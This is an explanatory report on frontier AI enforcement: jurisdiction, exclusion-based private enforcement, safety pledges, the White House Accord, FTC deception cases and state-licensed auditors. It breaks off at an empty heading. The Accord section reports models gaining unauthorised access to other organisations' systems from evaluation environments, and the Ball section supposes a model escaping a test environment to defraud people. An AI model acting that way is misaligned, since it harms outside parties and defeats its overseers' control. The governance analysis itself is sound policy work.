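# Which enforcement functions in frontier AI governance require a public body with territorial authority

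## What enforcement consists of and what territorial authority adds

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, contracts, voluntary commitments and institutions that apply to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that train them. It is part of a fast-growing field of law. State lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems.

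A rule for AI developers needs someone who can act when a developer breaks it. This could be another company, a private auditor or arbitrator, a government or an international organisation. Governments, unlike the private candidates, may lawfully use compulsion, which is the power to act on a person or an asset without that person's consent, if necessary by force. A public body with territorial authority is a state organ, or a body backed by states, that may lawfully use compulsion within a defined territory. Whether enforcement needs such a body depends on which part of enforcement is involved.

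### Frontier developers and compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. That level changes with the technology, so legislators have set numerical thresholds that companies can check for themselves. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model (one built on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Most of the heavier duties fall on these companies. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to meet opposition, according to a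 California Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and annually after that, whether the definitions still fit the frontier.

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers use to train and run models. Whether a developer falls under the Californian Act depends on a count of operations, which is the same wherever the training takes place. The equipment, however, is located in a particular state's territory and may belong to a company other than the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, with chip makers first, cloud providers second and model developers fourth. An enforcer can therefore go to the developer directly or work through its suppliers, though Curl and Rozenshtein say a general drawback of upstream interventions is that they are blunter.

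### Enforcement as distinct from standards and tests

Setting a standard, testing a model against it and enforcing it are separate functions, and SB 53 contains all three. The developer largely sets the standard itself. A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). The developer also assesses its models for catastrophic risk and publishes a summary with each new model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there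 is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A developer could do all this and then ignore its own framework. The Act deters this by requiring developers to comply with their published frameworks, which turns a company's promise into a legal obligation, and by setting civil penalties for violations. Legislators can adjust these parts separately. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly analysis, but kept the penalties in the final Act. An enforcer without good tests will struggle to prove a violation, but even an alarming test result changes nothing for the developer until someone with power over the developer acts.

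Enforcement itself comprises four functions:

- Deciding disputes: settling, with binding effect, whether a developer broke a rule or a commitment.
- Imposing sanctions: attaching a cost to the breach, such as a fine, an order to stop, a criminal penalty, or exclusion, which is the withholding of a benefit that the enforcer controls.
- Reaching developers: getting hold of the company, its managers, its money or its records.
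- Reaching compute: inspecting, cutting off or seizing the chips, data centres and cloud services on which the models depend.

A single case may require all four functions. A regulator that fines a developer imposes a sanction, and if the developer refuses to pay, the regulator must then find the developer's money. The functions are worth separating because an institution that performs one well may be ineffective at another.

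### Three kinds of jurisdiction

International lawyers divide the powers of states in a comparable way. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth), an influential 2018 statement of US foreign relations law. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is its authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to use its power to compel compliance. Lawyers distinguish the three because different limits apply to each.

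In a given case, a state can have one of these powers and lack another. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) gives the example of police who arrest a suspect for extradition to another state, although their own state may have no authority to legislate on what the suspect did. Civil courts often decide cases under foreign law. Oxman also warns against treating the categories as fully separate. Merely passing a statute or serving a summons can bring a diplomatic protest because it implies a threat of enforcement.

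The limits on adjudication are the least settled. According to the Restatement, modern customary international law generally does not limit the jurisdiction of a state's courts, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. Ryngaert thinks it at least potentially does, since a court that hears a dispute with hardly any link to its own state may intrude on the affairs of another. A few writers regard adjudication as a form of enforcement and see no extraterritorial problem, because courts sit in their own state's territory. The disagreement matters to a company with users in most countries because it affects how many countries' courts may hear a complaint against it.

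### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority on where these powers stop is the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and arrested him there. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days' imprisonment and a fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court.

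France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Court held, by a bare majority, that a state acting in its own territory may apply its laws and courts to acts committed abroad unless a rule prohibits it, and that France had shown no such rule. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court likened to Turkish territory, so Turkey could treat the offence as committed in Turkey even though Demons was on a French ship.

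In the same passage, the Court said that the first and foremost restriction on a state is that, without a permissive rule in custom or a treaty, it "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to fetch him. The criminal court relied, by France's account, on an article of the Turkish penal code that made a foreigner who harmed Turkey or a Turkish subject abroad liable to punishment "provided that he is arrested in Turkey".

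The permissive half of the judgment was contested from the start. Loder argued in his *Dissenting Opinion* that no state's criminal law can bind anyone outside its territory, and later conventions on the law of the sea did not adopt the ruling on collisions. Oxman considers it unclear whether a state may legislate about foreign conduct whenever nothing forbids it, or only on a recognised basis. In either case, he writes, the state must show a sufficient link to what it regulates. The standard in the Restatement (Fourth) is a "genuine connection".

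The restrictive half has held up much better. Oxman and Ryngaert take it as settled, and so does the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), which applies it to investigations as well as arrests. States have broken the rule, sometimes by abducting suspects, and courts in France, Israel and the United States have tried people seized this way. Critics have attacked the decisions to try them, and a ruling that a trial may proceed does not make the abduction lawful.

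### Home, market and host state

A frontier developer can have ties to several states at once, and different ties allow a state to do different things. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) cites the growth of multinational companies as one reason for the spread of laws that cover conduct abroad.

The home state is the state where a developer is incorporated and managed. It may regulate the company as its national, including what the company does in other countries. If a developer is incorporated in one state and managed from another, both can have a reasonable claim to be the home state, because countries determine a company's nationality differently. Many common-law countries use the place of incorporation, and many civil-law countries use the company's seat. The United States uses incorporation for some purposes, the principal place of business for others, and sometimes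 both.

The market state is a state where people buy or use the developer's models. It has authority over sales on its own territory. For decisions taken elsewhere, such as how to train a model or when to release it, it has to rely on their consequences: the Restatement (Fourth), as H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces it, recognises authority over conduct that has "a substantial effect" within a state's territory. This basis causes more friction than nationality does. In the Lotus case the effect was a sunken ship. Economic activity and online information can have effects in nearly every country, and a wide reading would let each of them regulate the same act. A French court nonetheless ordered the American company Yahoo in 2000 to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, whose servers and main audience were in the United States. European states used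 to criticise the United States for applying its competition law in this manner, Oxman notes, and European Community law later moved in the same direction. (The European Union is not a state, but for the powers that its members have transferred to it the same principles apply.)

The host state, where the compute is located, has the clearest claim because a state has authority over persons, property and conduct within its borders. But a territorial link can be very weak. Ryngaert questions whether a payment that merely passes through an American bank account to clear in dollars has a genuine connection with the United States, and one could ask the same about a developer that rents a few hours of cloud capacity from abroad.

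All three states may legislate for the same training run, so one can forbid what another permits or even requires. But under the Lotus judgment, none of them may send its officials into another's territory without permission.

### The compulsion test and the territory test

Two tests help show which enforcement functions need a public body with territorial authority. A function meets the compulsion test if, without compulsion, it would fail when its target refused to cooperate. It meets the territory test if it needs a person, an asset, a market or a machine within the enforcer's reach. Holding Demons for trial meets both tests. His objection to the court's authority made no difference because he was in custody, and he was in custody because he had come ashore in Constantinople.

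The answers often differ. A chip supplier that stops selling to a developer has imposed a sanction without compulsion, because it can refuse a sale without the buyer's cooperation. But the supplier does depend on control over particular goods. A court may give judgment against a company that stayed away from the hearing and owns nothing in the country. The judgment is complete, but the court may be unable to enforce any of it. The power to decide a case and the power to collect on a judgment can be separate. According to the American Society of International Law, the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its own soil even where its courts could not have heard the original case, but it may not seize property abroad to satisfy a judgment of its own courts, even if those courts had sound authority over the parties.

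An enforcement function can depend on something in a particular place without requiring a state. A supplier, for example, already has access to the stock it owns. Territorial authority extends beyond ownership and contract to people who never agreed to anything and property that belongs to someone else. This matters most when a function depends on a person or thing in a particular place and fails if the target refuses, because a private enforcer with neither the target's consent nor a benefit to withhold has few other options.

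It is also hard to tell whether a company is cooperating voluntarily. It may obey a private ruling only because it expects a court to enforce the ruling otherwise. Anyone applying the compulsion test therefore has to assume that the company keeps refusing, through ignored letters, unpaid fines and a closed office, and ask who could still act against it.

### A developer in three states

A hypothetical developer is incorporated in state A, trains its models in a data centre in state B and sells them in state C. It has publicly committed to let outside evaluators test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. It then releases a model that no outsider has tested and says it is only an update of an older one.

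Somebody has to decide whether the update counts as a new model. It could be a court in A or C, a regulator, or private arbitrators if the developer has agreed to accept their decision. Much may depend on whether the commitment is a clause in a contract, part of a framework that the law obliges the company to follow, or a paragraph on a website. The training records are in B and the engineers who can explain them are in A. Who can compel access to either if the developer refuses?

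If there was a breach, C might fine the company but be unable to collect the money. It might instead close its market to the company, but its own users would then lose access. A has the managers within its territory, but it may think the release lawful or want its national champion to stay ahead. B has the machines, but they may belong to a cloud company that made no commitments, and the developer may be able to move its next training run to a fourth state before B decides what to do. It is also unclear whether an international body could act in any of these states without that state's consent, and whose decision would count, and where, if A, B and C could not agree that there was a breach.

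## What companies can enforce by agreement and exclusion

Companies keep many agreements that no government enforces. In the example of the developer in three states, the developer's suppliers and customers could stop dealing with it even if A, B and C all failed to act. The case for governing frontier AI without a state rests on this possibility. It draws on trades in which merchants disciplined each other by exclusion, and on parts of international law that work similarly.

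### Merchants, diamond dealers and outcasts

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne could trust strangers. Two merchants might trade only once, so the fear of losing each other's future business would not deter cheating. In the model, a trader can pay a private judge, the law merchant, before a deal to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. Only a trader who has paid for this check may complain to the judge if he is then cheated, which gives traders a reason to keep paying for it. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. A cheat who refuses to pay goes on the judge's record, and traders who consult the record will no longer trust him.

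The judge in this model needs no bailiffs to enforce his judgments, but he must be honest. A corrupt judge could extort money from traders by threatening to record a false judgment against them, so Milgrom and his co-authors had to extend the model to deal with that.

Historians dispute whether the real fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) argue in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the counts of Champagne and other public authorities protected the merchants and enforced their contracts. Milgrom, North and Weingast themselves suggested that states later took over because a court that can seize a debtor's goods or jail him spares traders from having to keep track of one another.

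Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the diamond trade, which still enforced agreements largely by exclusion. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club in New York agree to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who are themselves dealers, and the club can punish a member who goes to court instead. The arbitrators keep a case secret as long as the loser pays. If he does not, the club posts a notice on its premises and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. A dealer who defaults in New York may then find no one to trade with in Antwerp or Tel Aviv. Dealers often hand over valuable stones on credit, with little paperwork, so a bad reputation can end a career. New York courts can enforce the club's awards, so the club is not wholly independent of the state, but the threat to a dealer's reputation is usually enough to make the loser pay.

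Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, applied the idea to international law to answer the old objection that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. Outcasting means denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. Their main modern example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). If a WTO panel finds that a member has broken the trade rules and the member does not comply, the organisation can authorise the injured member to suspend trade concessions, which it does by raising tariffs. The WTO itself seizes nothing and arrests nobody, but the injured member's customs officers collect the tariffs by compulsion at its border. The example therefore supports Hathaway and Shapiro's claim that law can work without a central police force, but it is weaker evidence that law can work without states.

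All three systems need someone to judge disputes, a way for others to learn of a breach, and someone who can withhold a benefit. The law merchant and the diamond club judge disputes and spread the news of breaches, and the traders withhold benefits. In the WTO, a panel judges, every member can read its report, and the injured state withholds benefits.

### The repeated-dealing condition

Exclusion deters a member only if future membership is worth more to it than cheating now. Suppose that membership is worth v in each period, that cheating brings a one-time gain g, and that the group then excludes the cheat for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the member gives to the next period compared with the present one. The member counts its loss as d × v for the next period, d² × v for the one after, and so on. These add up to d × v / (1 − d), so compliance pays if

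d × v / (1 − d) ≥ g.

With v = 10 and g = 60, a member with d = 0.9 would lose 90 by cheating, more than the 60 it would gain, so it complies. At d = 0.8 it would lose 40, so it cheats. Members comply when d is above g / (g + v), or about 0.86.

These figures overstate the group's power to deter cheating because they assume that it always discovers a breach and never readmits the cheat. If it has only an even chance of discovering the breach, the expected loss at d = 0.9 falls from 90 to 45, less than the gain of 60. If discovery is certain but the group readmits the cheat after five periods, the loss is about 37. The exclusion would have to last at least eleven periods to outweigh the gain. A private group that cannot force anyone to open their records may have particular trouble discovering breaches.

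The weight d depends on patience and on the chance that the relationship will continue. A developer with d = 0.95 would lose 190 from exclusion. If it comes to believe that it has a 15 per cent chance in each period of no longer needing the group, its effective d falls to about 0.81 and its loss to about 42, so it will now cheat for a gain of 60.

A developer that expects a decisive lead, meaning one its rivals could not close, is in roughly this position. The gain from one forbidden training run may look enormous, and its competitors' goodwill may soon matter little. Exclusion by those competitors is therefore least reliable when one developer is about to gain such a lead, which is also when many people would most want the rules to hold. The developer still needs chips, electricity and paying customers, so a chip maker may keep its leverage after a club of rival developers has lost its own.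 A modest lead can help, because a developer that is comfortably ahead gives up less by pausing, which lowers g.

For a developer that never joined, v is zero and the condition fails for any positive gain. A group can still put pressure on outsiders who want something from its members. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, another of Hathaway and Shapiro's examples, restrict trade in the controlled substances with states that stay out, which gives those states a reason to join. An AI safety club would need to withhold something comparable, such as chips that outsiders could not buy elsewhere. This would have little effect on a developer that makes its own chips or buys them from suppliers that also stayed out.

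### Suppliers, customers and insurers

AI companies already exclude people from using their models. A developer that offers its model as an online service can suspend an account without going to court, and it can choose its users in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and later added another 150 organisations. A partner that misused the model would risk losing access. Exclusion is a weaker sanction against a user who can open another account or switch to a rival's model, and it fails against anyone who has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without the developer's service.

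Exclusion of this kind enforces the developer's rules against its users. To enforce a rule against the developer, someone has to withhold what the developer needs. A chip maker or cloud provider can write inspections and safety tests into its contracts and stop supplying a customer that refuses them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia cut off a company called Megaspeed after it resisted inspections of AI chips, according to a headline shown alongside The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). A supplier can do this on its own, though legal duties may also push it to do so. Stopping deliveries does not retrieve chips that the customer already has.

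Business customers can act similarly. A bank could refuse to buy a model that no outsider had tested, or insist on a right to end the contract if the developer hid an incident. But customers would mostly be protecting themselves against problems like leaked data and failed transactions, and may care much less about harm to people outside the contract.

Insurers have a broader interest because they may have to pay for harm to third parties. They can refuse to insure a developer that lacks adequate safeguards, or charge it a higher premium. But a developer needs liability insurance mainly because courts could make it pay damages, so the insurer's leverage comes partly from the state. A rich developer can also choose to go without insurance and cover its own losses. Since a developer can't lose more than it owns, neither it nor its insurer has a full financial reason to prevent a disaster that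 would cost more than the company is worth.

Refusing to supply a developer also costs the supplier money. A cloud provider that earns much of its revenue from one developer will hesitate to disconnect it, particularly if a competitor would take the business. Excluding one dealer from the diamond trade costs each of the others little, but frontier AI has few developers and few large suppliers, so each exclusion is expensive, and one supplier willing to serve the excluded developer can undo it.

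Suppliers could try to solve this by agreeing to act together, but competition law may stop them. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court upheld an order to end a boycott by dress designers and manufacturers, who refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Guild inspected shops and used its own tribunals to deal with violations, and the Court counted this private system of rules and tribunals against it. Courts have since become more tolerant of some joint exclusions, and a narrow safety agreement might survive a challenge. But competitors would still need a public authority to permit, or at least not block, the kind of exclusion on which the strongest private systems depend.

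### Safety pledges

Most public promises by AI developers have no such arrangement behind them. In July 2023, seven American companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) classifies the text as a document enacted by a private-sector company, though the text also announced plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight of the companies' systems, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

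A company can also change its promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

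Anthropic amended the pledge openly rather than breaching it in secret, and there is a serious argument for the change. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. In the repeated-dealing condition, the gain from carrying on (g) is high when competitors are close behind, and no group was offering Anthropic a benefit (v) in return for restraint. The pledge therefore depended on the company's willingness to forgo that gain. California's SB 53 gives such a document legal force while it is in effect, but the developer can still amend it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

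### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from evaluation environments, and disclosures by OpenAI and Meta of their own testing incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

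The signatories describe four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
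- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

National Law Review points out that this structure is familiar in finance and other regulated industries. It could improve how a willing company manages its risks, but the Accord sets no penalty for an unwilling one and provides for no agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. The signatories did not settle who qualifies as independent, what auditors must test, whether anyone will publish the results, or what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

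The wording is also loose. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose binding conditions on foreign investments, analyzes it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each "should" implement the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could ever show a breach. The firmer "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

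That criticism is fair to most of the text, but one sentence near the end is an exception. In the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. A signatory would have trouble reconciling that commitment with doing nothing, but probably not with a half-hearted effort.

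The Accord lacks most of what makes exclusion work in the diamond club. Each company's own board committee judges its compliance. The other signatories may never learn of a breach, because the auditor reports to the board. Nvidia could in principle refuse to sell chips to an AI developer that broke its word, but it has not promised to. Mascellino reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

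The signatories concede in the text that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law, so a scandal at one company could bring regulation for all of them. This gives them some collective reason to behave and to press a careless member to do the same. The threat of regulation is a poor deterrent for that member, though, because the member would keep the whole gain from cheating and share the burden of new rules with its competitors. Trump's resistance to new AI rules weakens the threat further.

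Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud businesses, and AMD competes with Nvidia. If the signatories agreed to exclude a developer, it could still seek compute from companies that had made no such promise.

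The government has since given the Accord more structure. A White House task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days. It also commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force and co-leads a working group on implementing the Accord. Another of its leaders is to work out how developers can give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The task force told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

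On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The commitment for the boards is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

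Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that described the meeting as adding heft to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make some failures easier to spot, because it is easier to establish whether a company hired an auditor by December 31 than whether its controls are "robust". But the task force set no penalty for missing a deadline, and a company could meet all of them by hiring a sympathetic auditor and holding a short committee meeting.

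### Promises enforced as deception

A defender of voluntary commitments can reply that they are more binding than they look. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may break this law, even though nobody required it to adopt the safeguard.

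The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The agency later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, one of the largest penalties in the agency's history. The FTC can usually seek civil penalties when a company violates an existing order, but not for a first deceptive statement.

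Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a developer announced that an external auditor was monitoring its models when it had hired no one, the FTC would have a false statement of fact. If the developer had hired a lenient auditor, the FTC would have to show that "independent" or "robust" meant something specific to customers. The Accord's "we believe each company should" is closer to an opinion. The sentence about being committed is a better basis for a case, but a company could answer that it was committed and had not finished.

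The FTC would also have to connect the promise to consumers. It generally presumes that express claims about a product are material, and a business that bought a model because of its advertised safety tests could testify convincingly that the claims affected its decision. A pledge about what a developer does with an unreleased model in its own laboratory is less closely connected to anything the public buys, although some of the gravest risks may arise there.

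Even a successful case would mainly make the company tell the truth. A developer can avoid future liability by openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, or by never making a precise one. Strict enforcement may therefore encourage vaguer pledges. The FTC could still act against a company that left a promise published after it stopped honouring it. That would give customers more reason to believe the remaining promises, but no right to any particular safeguard.

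The reply also depends on the FTC, the kind of institution that voluntary commitments were supposed to make unnecessary. The FTC can demand documents, bring a case and ask a court to compel a company that refuses to cooperate. It would have a much harder time pursuing a developer with no presence or assets in the United States than one in San Francisco.

Politics affects whether the FTC acts at all. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any AI wrongdoing, CNA reported, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads the task force's committee on law enforcement and responsibility. Ferguson therefore helps lead the body implementing the voluntary Accord while chairing the agency that would have to sue a signatory over it. The president has also directed the FTC's work on deception towards other ends, telling the agency in a December 2025 executive order to publish its position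 on federal law overriding state rules that require AI models to deceive, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the FTC declines to pursue a broken safety promise, a state attorney general or a customer may be able to sue under state consumer law, but they would need a court to make the developer answer.

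## Private auditors and regulators licensed by a state

A government can delegate some of its enforcement work by authorising private firms to inspect developers and attaching legal consequences to what they find. This would give the firms more leverage than the external auditors in the White House Accord, whose reports go to the boards of the companies that hire them.

A state delegates regulatory work to private firms in steps. The legislature first decides what will depend on a firm's findings about a developer, such as permission to sell a model or protection from certain lawsuits. A public agency then licenses the firms, supervises them, and can withdraw their licences. The firms inspect developers, and some may also write detailed rules and impose sanctions. If a developer ignores the arrangement, a court or public official has to respond. Proposals and laws differ mainly in how much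 of the work between the first and last steps they leave to private bodies.

### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious proposal is in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. They think governments lack the technical skill to say what "fair" or "robust" means for an AI system. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but the public never chose them to decide how much risk or discrimination is acceptable.

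Hadfield and Clark propose separating the goals of regulation from the methods. The government sets the outcomes, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a general principle. Private regulators work out how to achieve them and sell their services to AI companies. Each company must buy from a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in better tools, such as software that continuously samples and audits a company's systems.

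One example is the risk that terrorists could use a frontier model to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A public group of experts would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model gives terrorists no significant help, and would decide what counts as high confidence. The group would re-examine the licensed companies, perhaps often at first, and could add specific measures as knowledge improved.

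In this model, the private regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects the developer and penalises violations. Its power to penalise comes from the government, which authorises it to collect fines from the companies that have signed up with it or impose requirements on them. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences. But a developer that refused to sign up with any private regulator would have no contract to break, and only the government could act against it.

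A private regulator could work in many countries, which appeals to Hadfield and Clark because they doubt that governments will agree on common rules. In their example, seven regulators check facial recognition systems by different methods. Canada licenses all seven, Japan the first six, and the United Arab Emirates the last four. A company that hires the first regulator can sell in Canada and Japan, while one that hires the fourth can sell in all three countries. The regulator needs no territory, but its approval is valuable because each country controls access to its own market.

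### Ball's opt-in model

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) borrows the idea of competing private regulators but lets developers decide whether to take part. A government commission of officials and outside experts would license the private bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit each developer once a year.

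In return, a certified developer would receive a safe harbour from tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) when other people misused its models. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which victims cannot sue when a swindler defrauds them by phone. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if a model escaped from a test environment and defrauded people. It would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

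The main penalty is the loss of the safe harbour, which a private body can withdraw from a developer that fails to comply. The commission can investigate the private bodies and revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, which ends the protection of every developer that body certified. A developer that never joins breaks no law and faces lawsuits as before.

This is a form of exclusion, but from a benefit that companies could not create among themselves. A trade club can expel a member, but only a public authority such as a legislature can limit the right of strangers to sue that member, and only within its own jurisdiction. Since American tort law is mostly state law, a safe harbour in one state might not protect a developer sued under the law of another, and Ball would prefer a single federal statute.

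The more developers fear lawsuits, the more reason they have to join. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, therefore argues in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that reforming liability law would undermine the scheme. Ball suggests weaker versions, in which the safe harbour could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. These would leave victims with more rights but give developers less reason to join.

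### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

The first version of California's SB 813 offered developers a similar bargain. According to Leicht, it would have shielded them from tort claims over misuse if they met the standards of private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general. Fathom, a policy organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Another draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly. The Act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the shield nor the commission.

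The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must propose the benchmarks and methods it would use and show that it can assess the risks of AI systems. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance. Auditors don't need the designation to work in California, and the Act doesn't give IVOs the power to write binding rules for developers or to fine them.

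The companion law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. An auditor that checked only a company's voluntary controls under the Accord might therefore not have to register, unless state law required the same controls.

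Registration mainly requires disclosure. Auditors list their certifications, the laws they work under and the standards they apply, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Their reports must describe any deficiencies and anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess.

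Neither law imposes a general duty on developers to be audited. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that Californians could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but both laws still allow developers to assess themselves. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are only a first step, creating the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

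A developer may still want an audit because of its effect in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the Act "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer, for example if it found a serious weakness and the developer released the model anyway. Either way the court decides, so the developer gets much weaker protection than under Ball's safe harbour.

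Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought the agency's deadline for publishing the IVO criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027. It also brought forward the registry of auditors, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date. The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029.

### Who punishes a false audit

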